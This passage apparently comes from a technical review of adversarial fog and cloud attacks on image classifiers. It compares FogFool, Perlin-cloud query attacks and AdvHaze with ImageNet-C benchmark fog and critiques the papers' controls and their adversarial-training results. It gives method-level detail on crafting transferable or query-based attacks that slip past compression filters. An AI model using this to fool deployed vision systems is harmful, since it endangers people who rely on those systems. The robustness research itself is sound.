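Zhuang and colleagues tested FogFool on two collections of aerial photographs. UC Merced (UCM) has 21 kinds of land use with 100 images each. NWPU-RESISC45 has 45 kinds of scene with 700 images each, but they left out the "cloud" class because adding fog could make that label correct. They trained eight convolutional networks on 80% of each collection and attacked the rest, counting only the images that a network had labelled correctly before fog was added. With full access to the weights, FogFool caused errors on 96.8% of UCM images and 99.96% of NWPU images, averaged over the eight networks. PGD on pixels reached 99.8% and 99.97%.

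FogFool forced a chosen wrong label on 97.7% of UCM images, a higher success rate than when any wrong label would do. A chosen wrong label is still an error, so the untargeted search must have missed some fogs that would have worked. The difference is only three or four images per network.

### FogFool on unseen networks

For the transfer test, Zhuang and colleagues computed the fog on three networks together (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2) and tried it on the other five. They ran seven pixel attacks the same way. The best of these on both datasets was TI-FGSM, which smooths the slopes before each step. The success rates were:

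| Target | UCM, FogFool | UCM, TI-FGSM | NWPU, FogFool | NWPU, TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.2% | 19.4% | 74.6% | 48.4% |
| VGG16 | 41.8% | 40.6% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 56.8% | 61.8% | 89.1% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet-201 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 91.3% | 87.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.6% | 68.9% | 87.5% | 84.6% |
| Average | 51.6% | 50.6% | 83.7% | 76.3% |

FogFool's headline result is 83.7% on NWPU, where it won on all five networks. But much of its lead comes from AlexNet, a network from 2012. Without AlexNet, FogFool's average lead on NWPU shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.8, and on UCM it falls 5 points behind.

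Zhuang and colleagues also don't report how much their pixel attacks were allowed to change each pixel. Pixel attacks transfer better when this limit is higher, so a lead of 3 points could vanish if the limit were, say, 12/255 instead of 8/255.

The tests also favoured both methods, because the substitute and target models were trained on the same images. An attacker who had to collect and label separate photographs would probably do worse.

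Of the three attacks in this section, FogFool has the best control for whether heavy fog alone would cause the errors. Zhuang and colleagues applied their fog without optimization, at blending strengths from 0 to 0.9. Up to the default of 0.6, most networks lost less than 10% of their clear-air accuracy, and beyond that accuracy fell steeply. Fog of the same density optimized on substitute networks removed half of the correct answers on UCM and five sixths on NWPU, so the optimization clearly matters, even against networks it didn't use.

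The control is somewhat loose. "Most" allows for a network that random fog hurts badly, and AlexNet would be the likeliest one. The results are also averaged over the two datasets, which may differ. And the default strength is right at the edge of the steep fall, where the networks are already close to failing and a small change has a large effect. Measuring how dangerous the search is in light haze would require repeating the transfer test at a strength of 0.2 or 0.4.

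### Compression and filtering

Many systems compress or clean images before classifying them, which can destroy an attack. Zhuang and colleagues tested two such steps on UCM images attacked with FogFool, PGD and AutoAttack. One was JPEG compression at quality 50, and the other was total variation minimization, which discards half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image as smoothly as the remaining pixels allow.

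JPEG compression cut FogFool's success rate on ResNet-50 from about 97% to 30.1%. After the same compression, AutoAttack's rate was only 2 points lower, at 28.1%, and PGD's was 21.6%. ResNet-50 correctly classified about 70% of the foggy images once compression had disturbed the optimized pattern. Since compression doesn't thin the fog, this is further evidence against heavy fog cover as the cause of the misclassifications.

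Total variation minimization gave a much larger gap. On DenseNet-121, FogFool kept 68.3%, against 23.8% for PGD and 22.8% for AutoAttack. The paper attributes this to the smoothness of the fog, which a smoothing filter can't remove. That may be right, but the filter also damages a foggy picture more than a clear one, because the fog has already reduced the scene to 40% of its contrast and the filter smooths away faint variation, so more of the roofs and roads are lost. Some of the 68.3% may be errors that random fog plus the filter would cause anyway. Running images with unoptimized fog through the same filter would show how many.

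### Searching 58 numbers by query

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, attacked classifiers on the same two datasets by querying them. Their attack needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to its labels, but not its weights or a substitute model.

A Perlin cloud with grids of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 cells per side has 5,709 gradient vectors, or 11,418 numbers, which is far too many to tune by trial and error. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a small generator network that turns 52 numbers into all five grids. They trained it against a second network that learned to tell the generated grids from ordinary random ones, using 5,000 random grids of each size as examples. Five more numbers set the weight of each grid in the cloud, and one sets the cloud's thickness. The attacker tunes only these 58 numbers,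 which can't produce most possible Perlin clouds, but whatever they do produce should look like a cloud.

To tune them, Ma and colleagues use differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates and needs no slopes:

1. Draw 100 random sets of 58 numbers.
2. For each set, pick three others at random and compute first + 0.5 × (second − third). If one of the 58 numbers is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 in the three, the result is 0.4.
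3. Make a child that takes each number from this mixture with probability 0.8 and from the original set otherwise.
4. Render both clouds, query the target, and keep whichever scores better.
5. Repeat with the new population until the target errs or the count reaches 3,000 queries.

The attack minimizes a score equal to the probability of the true label plus 0.25 times the mean squared change in the pixels. The second term is meant to keep the clouds thin, but it is weak. With brightness running from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.2 adds only 0.01 to the score, the same as raising the true label's probability by one percentage point. The main limit on the cloud is the cap on its thickness, which lets through at least 35% of the scene's light at the densest point.

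| | UCM, success | UCM, queries | NWPU, success | NWPU, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin clouds | 90.7% | 207 | 94.7% | 149 |
| Square Attack | 98.7% | 229 | 99.8% | 98 |
| SimBA-DCT | 89.8% | 581 | 93.7% | 434 |

These are averages over eight networks, on 400 images from UCM and 500 from NWPU, and the query counts include only successful attacks. Square Attack, which tries coloured squares and keeps the ones that help, succeeded more often than the cloud attack with about as many queries. SimBA-DCT, which tries wave patterns, needed about three times as many queries as the cloud attack.

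The query counts seem too low for the search to have contributed much. Ma and colleagues define the number of queries as the number of rounds times 100, so a success in the first round counts as 100 queries and any later success as at least 200. The average of 149 on NWPU therefore means that at least half of the successes came in the first round. For VGG16, the average was 115, so at least 85% did. That is the lowest average for any network, as expected if every success counts as at least 100 queries, whereas Square Attack's lowest was 36.

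The first round tries 100 random clouds and 100 mixtures of them, all generated without using the target's answers. If the counting works as described, then for more than four fifths of the NWPU images that VGG16 labeled correctly in clear air, at least one of these clouds was enough to fool it.

This doesn't mean that any cloud would fool the classifier. If a random cloud fooled it 3% of the time, independently of the others, 100 tries would fool it 95% of the time, so how safe the classifier looks depends on the number of tries. Ma and colleagues don't report the success rate for one random cloud or for a hundred, although the first population contains the data for both. The right control for a query-based attack is a purely random search with the same number of queries.

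Random search is competitive here because the cloud has so few parameters. By the linear estimate used earlier for random fogs, the best of 100 random samples achieves 2.5/√(3n) of the possible rise in the loss, where n is the number of parameters. This is 19% for 58 parameters and 0.6% for the coefficients of diamond-square fog.

Co and colleagues had already attacked classifiers through the settings of a noise generator in 2019. They used Bayesian optimization to tune procedural noise, which is noise generated by a formula such as Perlin's. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings and uses it to choose the next query. It works well with a handful of settings but gets slow and unreliable with many, so it suits a generator with a few global controls better than a cloud with 58 settings.

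### Clouds that transfer because they are heavy

Ma and colleagues also tested the clouds found for each network on the other seven. On average, 41% transferred on UCM and 59% on NWPU, but the rate varied between networks. On UCM, clouds found for ResNet-101 fooled the smaller ResNet-18 in 55.7% of cases, while those found for ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-101 in only 29.6%.

The authors suggest that complex networks make better substitutes, but there may be a simpler explanation. The search stops at the first cloud that fools the substitute, so a network that is hard to fool will yield only a very disruptive cloud, which is likely to disrupt other networks too. On NWPU, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201 were the hardest targets for transferred clouds and the best sources of them, while AlexNet was the easiest target (79%) and the worst source (43%). UCM shows roughly the same inverse pattern. If the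 disruptive clouds are simply the thick ones, they transfer mostly because they hide more of the image. Listing the thickness of the clouds found for each network would test this.

### Cost and controls

| | AdvHaze, per pixel | FogFool | Perlin clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers the attacker tunes | About 100,000, then smoothed | About 150,000, smoothed every round | 58 |
| What the attacker needs | One substitute's weights | Three substitutes' weights | The target's probabilities |
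| Work per picture | 10 steps | 20 steps through three networks | 149 to 207 queries on average |
| Success on a hidden target | 20% to 46% on ImageNet | 52% on UCM, 84% on NWPU | 91% on UCM, 95% on NWPU |
| Control for cover | Even haze, tuned | Random fog of equal density | None |

The success rates in the first column aren't comparable with the others, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the aerial image datasets have 21 and 44. The two aerial papers also attack partly different networks.

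Query attacks appear to succeed more often, but a service can notice some 200 versions of the same photograph arriving in a row. It can also return only the label, which withholds the score this search needs. A transfer attack sends a single image that looks like any other foggy photograph, but the attacker must first train the substitute models.

### Whether smooth patterns transfer better

Zhuang and colleagues argue that FogFool transfers because its perturbations are smooth. In their account, fine pixel noise fits the peculiarities of the network used to generate it, whereas broad patterns disturb features that different networks share. This is plausible, and one comparison in their results supports it. TI-FGSM, the pixel attack that smooths its gradients, transferred better than plain MI-FGSM, at 51% against 35% on UCM and 76% against 57% on NWPU.

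Gao and colleagues tested a smoothed version of MI-FGSM as a baseline on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, with the same 10/255 limit. It did worse than the unsmoothed version in eleven of the twelve transfers. From DenseNet-161 to ResNet-50, for instance, smoothing lowered the success rate from 71% to 51%. Whether smoothing helps seems to depend on the pictures and the networks, so the aerial results may not apply to a street camera.

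Kaufmann and colleagues computed the eight core attacks of the ImageNet-UA benchmark on a substitute network and tried them on others. They compared the results with those of random versions of the same attacks, using 1,000 test images. Fog isn't among the eight, but Snow is, and so is Wood, which overlays broad wavy rings. The table gives the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, which is 75.2% on clean pictures. The three substitutes are ViT-small, ConvNeXt-V2-tiny and an adversarially trained Swin-small.

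| Attack | Random version | Computed on ViT | Computed on ConvNeXt | Computed on Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise (L∞) | 74.1% | 67.9% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Snow | 74.8% | 38.1% | 32.1% | 29.2% |
| Wood | 55.7% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Average of the eight | 56.4% | 43.2% | 42.1% | 37.0% |

Snow transferred much better than pixel noise, which gives some support to using weather effects as transfer attacks. Random snow barely reduced ResNet-50's accuracy, but snow optimized on another network cut it by about half. Snow's small bright flakes aren't smooth, though, and Wood's broad rings gained nothing from optimization on a substitute. If smoothness were the main cause of transfer, Wood should have transferred better than snow. The strengths of these attacks aren't matched, so the table can't be used to rank them precisely.

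Zhuang and colleagues also measured how much each attack shifted the networks' internal features of a picture in similar ways in the substitutes and in the target. They compared the shifts using linear CKA, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. FogFool had the highest average on both datasets, although on UCM it was effectively tied, at 0.3944 to 0.3942.

The scores for individual networks don't support the explanation well. On UCM, FogFool had the highest similarity of all eight attacks for EfficientNet-B0 but the lowest success rate against it. On NWPU, its success rate against AlexNet was far higher than that of any pixel attack, although three of those attacks had higher similarity. The networks also made different errors on foggy UCM images, which ResNet-50 tended to label as golf courses and DenseNet-201 as rivers.

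The evidence that smooth patterns survive compression better is no stronger. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, also at JPEG quality 50, compression did little against BIM, an iterated pixel attack with a limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), and they suggest that clouds lose more of their effect. Zhuang and colleagues found the opposite with PGD, a nearly identical attack. Different noise strengths could explain both results, but only one of the two papers reports the strength it used.

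A cleaner test would run ordinary PGD and FogFool from the same random fog, both with a limit of 9.6/255, so that only the blur differed. If the two attacks transferred equally well, their transfer would come from the loss of contrast, which brings every network closer to an error.

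## How optimized fog differs from benchmark fog

To measure how much optimization adds to fog's effect on a classifier, an evaluator needs to know the effect of the same fog without optimization. The usual baseline is the fog in ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this test set, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. Fog is one of the 15, and each image gets its own random fog pattern.

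### The ImageNet-C fog formula

The copy of the code in yamle shows how the fog gets into the picture. The program draws a diamond-square map P, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a constant c and adds it to the photograph x. It then shrinks the sum so that nothing exceeds M, the brightest value in the original photograph:

x′ = (x + c·P) · M / (M + c)

Most photographs have at least one pixel near full brightness, so M is usually about 1. The formula then becomes

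x′ = (x + c·P) / (1 + c) = t·x + (1 − t)·P, with t = 1/(1 + c)

This is the additive rule from earlier, and so the scattering model with a uniform transmission and no role for depth. The five severities pair c with a roughness decay:

| Severity | c | Roughness decay | Transmission t | Range of the fog pattern, 1 − t | Amplitude shrinks per level by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4 |
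| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

Severity changes both the thickness and the texture of the fog. The fog at severities 3 and 4 is equally thick and differs only in roughness, so comparing a classifier's accuracy on the two shows the effect of texture alone.

The last column is the square of the decay because the ImageNet-C code draws each random number from a range scaled by the amplitude, then multiplies it by the amplitude again. The earlier amplitudes for decays of 2 and 1.4 assume a single division per level, so they greatly overstate the roughness of ImageNet-C fog. Its roughest setting, 1.4, is equivalent to a decay of about 2 in a program that divides once. At severity 5, a coefficient at the finest level can change its pixel by about half a step on the 0–255 scale, compared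 with about six steps in a program that divides once by 1.4. An attack that uses 1.4 without the second multiplication therefore allows about ten times as much fine grain as the benchmark contains.

Like any fog added by this rule, ImageNet-C fog has dark gaps between its banks. At severity 5, a bright pixel (0.8) in a gap where P = 0.1 darkens to 0.28, while a dark pixel (0.2) in a bank where P = 0.9 brightens to 0.73. The fog pattern can vary by 0.75 across the picture, three times the scene's remaining contrast of 0.25.

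Dim photographs get thicker fog than bright ones at the same severity. If the brightest value in a night scene is 0.5, its transmission at severity 1 is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25, which an ordinary photograph reaches only at severity 5. The airlight in that scene can't exceed 0.5.

For 32 × 32 images, as in CIFAR-10, the code uses much milder values of c, between 0.2 and 1.5. The heaviest fog there has t = 0.40, the same as the lightest ImageNet-C fog, so "severity 5" refers to different fog densities on the two datasets. The adapted copy draws the map at the size of the image, so it stops with an error on the common 224 × 224 input unless a programmer adds the cropping step.

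### Benchmark fog that thickens with distance

"Fog 3D", the depth-based haze from Kar and colleagues, is one of 20 corruptions in the 3D Common Corruptions set. It uses a single airlight, a single scattering coefficient and depth from MiDaS, which makes it the closest thing to an unoptimized AdvHaze. Its published formula has no random numbers, so the strength setting, the photograph and its depth map completely determine the fog.

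Kar and colleagues also chose how thick the fog should be at each of five severities. To match the levels in ImageNet-C, they adjusted the strength of each corruption that has a counterpart there until its average SSIM over all images matched its counterpart's. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows of two pictures, and equals 1 when the pictures are identical.

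Two fogs with the same average similarity can leave the object more visible in one image than in the other. Suppose an object at depth 5 fills half of the picture and the background is at depth 20. With β = 0.1, depth-based fog leaves the object 61% of its contrast and the background 14%, an average of 37%. ImageNet-C fog with the same average leaves 37% everywhere. The depth-based fog is therefore easier for a classifier that relies mostly on the object and harder for one that relies on the background.

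*3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition* applies the set to the ImageNet validation photographs and reports that it reveals weaknesses that the ordinary corruptions miss. The whole set also covers blur, lighting and camera movement, so this finding doesn't show whether fog with depth is harder than fog without it.

### What the search changes

| | ImageNet-C fog | Fog 3D | Optimized noise-field fog | AdvHaze, per pixel |
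|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | c and decay | Airlight and β | Blending rule, decay, strength limit | Depth map, allowed range of A and β |
| Random | All noise coefficients | Nothing in the formula | Starting coefficients | Nothing |
| Searched | Nothing | Nothing | Noise coefficients | A and β at each pixel |
| Depends on the photograph | Only through its brightest value | Through depth | Through the classifier's loss | Through depth and the loss |
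| Depends on the classifier | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the accuracy estimates | Average over random fogs | Accuracy at one fog per severity | Accuracy in the worst fog found | Accuracy in the worst haze found |

Benchmark fog is the same for every classifier, so when two laboratories test on the same ImageNet-C files, any difference between their scores comes from their classifiers. Optimized fog is computed separately for each classifier. Unless the laboratories also use the same step size, number of steps and starting points, a difference in scores may come from the optimization instead.

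A search that stays within the benchmark's own formula can't make the fog thicker. With a uniform transmission t, every pattern leaves t·x of the scene in the picture, and the attacker controls only where the bright and dark patches fall. In AdvHaze, the search controls β, so it can thicken the haze. A dark object at depth 5 starts with t = 0.61 and can end with t = 0.37. Some of the attack's success may come from hiding more of the scene. To measure how much, an evaluator would have to report the average transmission before and after the search.

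The search needn't change the texture much either. Coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 have a root-mean-square size of 0.58. If PGD pushes every coefficient to the end of its range, that size rises to 1, so each level of the map grows by a factor of at most about 1.7. When all levels grow by the same factor, rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 cancels the change. Optimized fog can therefore have almost the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns as benchmark fog, but the search chooses thousands of small changes that together mislead the classifier.

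It follows that the gap between random and optimized fog should widen with severity, which anyone could test on the five severities. At severity 1 the amplitude drops by a factor of 4 per level, and the 63 coefficients of the three coarsest levels produce nearly all of the visible pattern. With so few useful coefficients, random search can achieve a good part of what PGD can. At severity 5 many more coefficients matter. The gap should also be wider at severity 4 than at severity 3, although the fog is equally thick at both.

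### Making the comparison fair

Classifiers are often less accurate in optimized fog than in benchmark fog for reasons unrelated to the search, most commonly because the optimized fog is denser. If c = ε/255 in the fog attack of Kang and colleagues, as assumed earlier, the ImageNet-C range corresponds to values of ε between 383 and 765. Only one of their six strengths, 512, lies in that range, and it matches severity 2 almost exactly. Their top three strengths have 3 to 11 times the c of severity 5, so accuracy at ε = 8,192 would probably be lower than on ImageNet-C even without any search.

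Roughness matters, as explained above, and neither version of the ImageNet fog attack has a stated decay. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved their foggy images as lightly compressed JPEGs, whereas an attack usually passes its unrounded image straight to the classifier. Compression can undo much of an attack, as it did with FogFool on ResNet-50, though the compression there was probably heavier than in ImageNet-C.

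A fair comparison needs to generate the optimized and random fog with the same program, using the same c, decay, crop and rescaling, and to process the finished images in the same way. If an evaluator replaces the benchmark's min-max step with a fixed scale to help the search, they should use that scale for the random fog too.

The best-matched test for fog so far is Zhuang and colleagues' comparison of FogFool with random fog, at the same transmission as severity 1. They found a large gap, but it may not carry over to ImageNet, because sorting aerial photographs into a few dozen scene types is a much easier task.

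### Three networks in both kinds of fog

Kang and colleagues show random and optimized versions of their attacks side by side. They write that the random versions affect classifiers only minimally, while the optimized ones reveal confident errors. The optimized snowflakes are fainter than the random ones and still do more damage, so thicker cover can't explain the difference. For fog, they claim that their attack tests classifiers more rigorously than random fog does. A row of example pictures can illustrate such a gap but can't measure it, and the effect of random fog can be minimal only when the fog is thin, since at their highest strengths a random cloud would hide almost everything.

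Three ordinary networks have been scored on both random benchmark fog and optimized fog, though in separate papers. For benchmark fog, Hendrycks and Dietterich report a Corruption Error, which is the sum of a classifier's error rates over the five severities, divided by AlexNet's sum on the same pictures and multiplied by 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. For optimized fog, Kang and colleagues report the UAR, where higher is better. The last column converts the UAR back to an average accuracy over the six strengths.

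| Network | Error on clear ImageNet pictures | Corruption Error, benchmark fog | UAR, optimized fog | Average accuracy, optimized fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 97 | 20.1 | 15% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 78 | 20.3 | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 66 | 15.8 | 12% |

ResNet-50 is clearly the best of the three in benchmark fog and the worst in optimized fog. The 4.5-point UAR difference between the two ResNets is too large to be due to chance, given 5,000 test images. SqueezeNet does almost as badly as AlexNet in random fog but withstands optimized fog as well as ResNet-18 does.

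This doesn't prove that the search caused the reversal, because the two tests also differ in density and in the number of classes (1,000 against 100). The comparison also assumes that both papers used the standard public weights, which they probably did. Ruling out density would require testing random fog at the six strengths Kang and colleagues used. Still, anyone who chose a network for foggy conditions by its Corruption Error would have picked the one that was easiest to attack.

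Corruption Error is a model's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, so a ResNet-50 with a score of 66 would mislabel 53% of foggy pictures if AlexNet mislabeled 80%. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) gives the same 66 for a plain ResNet-50 and 61 for one pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection. That five-point difference is at most five points of accuracy, since AlexNet's error can't exceed 100%.

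### Random and optimized attacks across the whole suite

Kaufmann and colleagues took more careful measurements of the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA, which include Snow but not Fog. They ran each attack once with random settings and once with the search, then compared both results with the mean Corruption Error (mCE), the average Corruption Error across all 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. All six networks are ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup train on altered or blended pictures, and the last two networks trained on pixel attacks.

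| Training | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy, random attacks | Accuracy, optimized attacks (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L2 pixel attacks | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞ pixel attacks | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

Under the same attacks, the standard network is 55.2% accurate when the settings are random and 1.6% accurate when the search chooses them, so the search accounts for the difference.

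Across the six networks, the correlation between mCE on ImageNet-C and accuracy under random attacks is −0.93, so networks with fewer errors on ImageNet-C also tend to do better on random attacks. For optimized attacks the correlation is +0.82, so networks with worse ImageNet-C scores tend to withstand them better. These correlations agree with the main text of the paper, where Kaufmann and colleagues tie ImageNet-C to the non-optimized attacks, but not with the caption of this table, which ties it to the optimized ones.

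Six networks are a small sample, and the positive correlation comes entirely from the two that trained on pixel attacks. Among the other four, those with better mCE also have slightly better UA2, but all four have a UA2 below 5%, so the improvement hardly matters in practice.

Part of the reversal also comes from differences in clear-weather accuracy. The standard network labels 76.1% of clean pictures correctly, against 56.1% and 54.5% for the two trained on pixel attacks. Random attacks lower the standard network's accuracy by 21 points and the other two's by 13 and 14. Measured by this drop, the adversarially trained networks are more robust even to random attacks, and they score badly on ImageNet-C because their clean accuracy is so much lower. To account for this problem, Hendrycks and Dietterich's Relative Corruption Error subtracts a classifier's clean error before dividing, so it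 counts only the errors that the corruption adds. By that measure, they found that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, although the mCE had improved steadily.

### How much of the damage comes from the search

The averages don't show the large differences between attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues list the eight attacks separately in their transfer test, where the standard ResNet-50 has 75.2% accuracy on clean pictures. Its average accuracy under the optimized attacks is 13.2% there instead of 1.6%, so the settings must have been different, perhaps weaker. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

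| Attack | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, optimized | Points lost to the random version | Further points lost to the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 74.3% | 0.0% | 0.9 | 74.3 |
| Snow | 74.8% | 3.1% | 0.4 | 71.7 |
| Pixel | 74.1% | 4.8% | 1.1 | 69.3 |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 10.0% | 19.4 | 45.8 |
| Elastic | 62.8% | 22.2% | 12.4 | 40.6 |
| Wood | 55.7% | 30.8% | 19.5 | 24.9 |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 30.4% | 27.5 | 17.3 |
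| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 4.3% | 68.9 | 2.0 |

Random snow barely affects the network's accuracy, but optimized snow reduces it severely. Kaleidoscope's random polygons already cover so much of the image that they cause most of the errors, and optimizing them adds few more.

Fog could fall anywhere between these two, depending on its thickness. At t = 0.4 it probably resembles Elastic or Glitch, where the random version lowers accuracy moderately and the search lowers it more. At t = 0.03 it would resemble Kaleidoscope. Thick fog is therefore a poor choice for showing what optimization can do, even though it gives the lowest accuracies.

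The same test ranks four networks differently depending on which version of the attacks it uses:

| Network | Average accuracy, random attacks | Average accuracy, optimized attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 74.7% | 12.2% |
| ViT-small | 69.2% | 6.5% |
| Swin-small, trained on L∞ attacks | 58.2% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 13.2% |

ResNet-50 is last under random attacks and second under optimized ones. ViT-small goes from second to last.

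### Reading a benchmark fog score

A classifier's accuracy in random fog is an upper limit on its accuracy in the worst fog, provided both fogs come from the same set. If a random fog from the set makes the classifier misclassify a picture, the worst fog in the set does too. A classifier that scores 30% at severity 5 will therefore score at most 30%, apart from a fraction of a point of sampling error, against an attacker who can choose any fog of the same thickness and roughness.

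A classifier can score well on benchmark fog and still fail on optimized fog. Suppose that for every photograph, one random fog in 1,000 fools the classifier. Its benchmark accuracy is 99.9%, but its accuracy in the worst fog for each photograph is zero. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average-case performance, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier. In their tests, a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing gave substantial robustness to common perturbations even though attackers had already found a way around it.

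The single score also combines two weaknesses. An accuracy of 60% could mean that 40% of the pictures fail in every fog of that thickness, because too little of the object remains visible. It could also mean that every picture fails in 40% of those fogs, because the classifier is sensitive to where the patches fall. ImageNet-C can't distinguish these cases because it has only one fog per picture at each severity.

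If a classifier gets 60% of foggy pictures right, testing it again with a second random fog on every picture would help show whether its errors depend on the picture or on the fog. If they depend only on the picture, the classifier gets the same 60% right both times. If every picture has a 60% chance of being classified correctly under each random fog, it gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% right both times. A result near 36% would strongly suggest that an attacker has plenty of room to fool the classifier by choosing the fog, and the test takes one extra pass through the test set and no gradients. A result near 60% would be less conclusive, because the fogs that fool the classifier may be too rare to turn up in two draws.

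For some purposes, the average is the right measure. Kar and colleagues argue that most real-world failures come from natural changes in images rather than from adversaries, and they chose their corruptions accordingly. If benchmark fog looks enough like real fog, a road-sign classifier's error rate on a foggy morning should be closer to its benchmark error rate than to its error rate under attack.

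Rare fog patterns still turn up when there are enough pictures. A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If one fog pattern in 10,000 fooled the classifier, that would be about 11 bad frames an hour, probably in clusters, since fog changes little from one frame to the next. A benchmark that draws one fog pattern per picture would put this classifier's accuracy at 99.99% and wouldn't show what the rare failures look like. A search would find a fog that fools the classifier for almost any photograph, but it wouldn't measure how often such fog occurs.

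## Training a classifier on optimized fog

A defender can run the same search as an attacker and add the resulting fogs to the training set. Kang and colleagues did this for Fog and nine other attacks. They trained 87 classifiers against these attacks at various strength limits, then ran 87 attacks on each one.

### The training loop

For fog, the classifier is a ResNet-50 and the data are the photographs of ImageNet-100. For each batch of 256 photographs, the program does this:

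1. Pick a wrong class at random for each photograph, as the label the attack will try to force.
2. Draw a fog strength at random, uniformly between 0 and the limit ε.
3. Run 10 steps of PGD on the noise coefficients, against the classifier as it currently stands.
4. Update the classifier's weights once, using only the foggy pictures and their true labels.

Training lasts 90 epochs (passes through all the photographs), and the learning rate falls tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 80. The random strength in step 2 keeps the classifier from training only on the thickest fog. Kang and colleagues say this randomness helps most against weak attacks.

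Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. With ten attack steps, each photograph needs 11 pairs of passes per epoch, compared with one in ordinary training. ImageNet-100 has about 128,000 training photographs, so 90 epochs take roughly 127 million pairs of passes instead of 11.5 million. Kang and colleagues estimated that adversarial training takes at least 192 hours on one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, or a full day on their eight-processor machines. They also needed a separate classifier for each limit, so covering the seven fog limits from 128 to 8,192 would take over 1,300 processor-hours.

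### What the classifier gains

An ordinary ResNet-50 averages about 12% accuracy across the six fog strengths. For each strength, the table gives the best accuracy that training against an attack achieved, which is the ATA used in the UAR score.

| Strength | Fog | Snow | Elastic | L2 pixel attack | L∞ pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.8% | 84.0% | 85.9% | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 83.8% | 81.1% | 83.2% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
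| 3 | 79.0% | 77.7% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 76.2% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 65.6% | 75.6% | 72.6% | 66.9% |
| 5 | 67.9% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 59.1% | 40.1% |
| 6 | 64.7% | 41.2% | 22.5% | 19.9% | 12.9% |

The six fog values average 75%, so training raises the average by at most 63 points. The gain for any single classifier may be smaller, because each value comes from whichever fog-trained classifier did best at that strength.

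It's also unclear how many of those points came from the search, because all 87 classifiers were trained on searched distortions. The missing control is a ResNet-50 trained for the same 90 epochs on random fog of the same strengths. It would need no attack steps, so it would take about a tenth of the compute, and it might well recover most of the gain.

### Why fog looks easier to learn than pixel noise

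The table shows that the thickest fog Kang and colleagues used was still learnable, but it is weak evidence about how fog compares with noise in general. They chose the fog strengths to match the L∞ column, and fog is easier to learn than pixel noise only at the top two strengths, where the matching failed. This includes the large gap in the last row. At strength 4, fog is harder to learn than Elastic or the L2 attack.

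Kang and colleagues caution that for Fog, Snow, Gabor and Elastic, they "are not confident that PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation", although PGD is a strong attack in most cases.

One explanation is that the test fog was far from the worst possible. Suppose that each coefficient starts at a random point in a range one unit wide, and that the loss changes in proportion to each coefficient. With the step sizes given earlier, the 10-step training search then achieves about 19% of the possible rise in the loss, and the 200-step test search about 69%. A search that achieved the full rise would lower the accuracies in the fog column. The test attack also has to force one particular wrong class, which makes the classifier look better.

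The other explanation is that networks can learn to classify images through smooth fog. At ε = 8,192, if the amount of fog is ε/255 as assumed earlier, an edge of 128 brightness levels in the clear photograph shrinks to about 4 levels. Whether the classifier can still detect that edge depends on how much the fog varies over short distances.

| | Decay of 2, one division per level | Decay of 2, squared as in ImageNet-C |
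|---|---|---|
| What is left of a 128-level edge | 4 levels | 4 levels |
| Most that one coefficient can add at level 5, where points lie 8 pixels apart | 2.6 levels | about 0.1 level |

In the right-hand column, the network could recover most of the scene by subtracting the average brightness around each pixel and amplifying what remains. In the left-hand column, the attacker can draw false edges more than half as strong as the true ones, and this subtraction wouldn't remove them. The decay in Kang and colleagues' attack isn't stated, so either column could apply.

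Both explanations fit the plateau between ε = 2,048 and ε = 8,192. The weak search seems more likely, because the step rule alone keeps most coefficients from reaching the end of their range.

### Clean accuracy and other attacks

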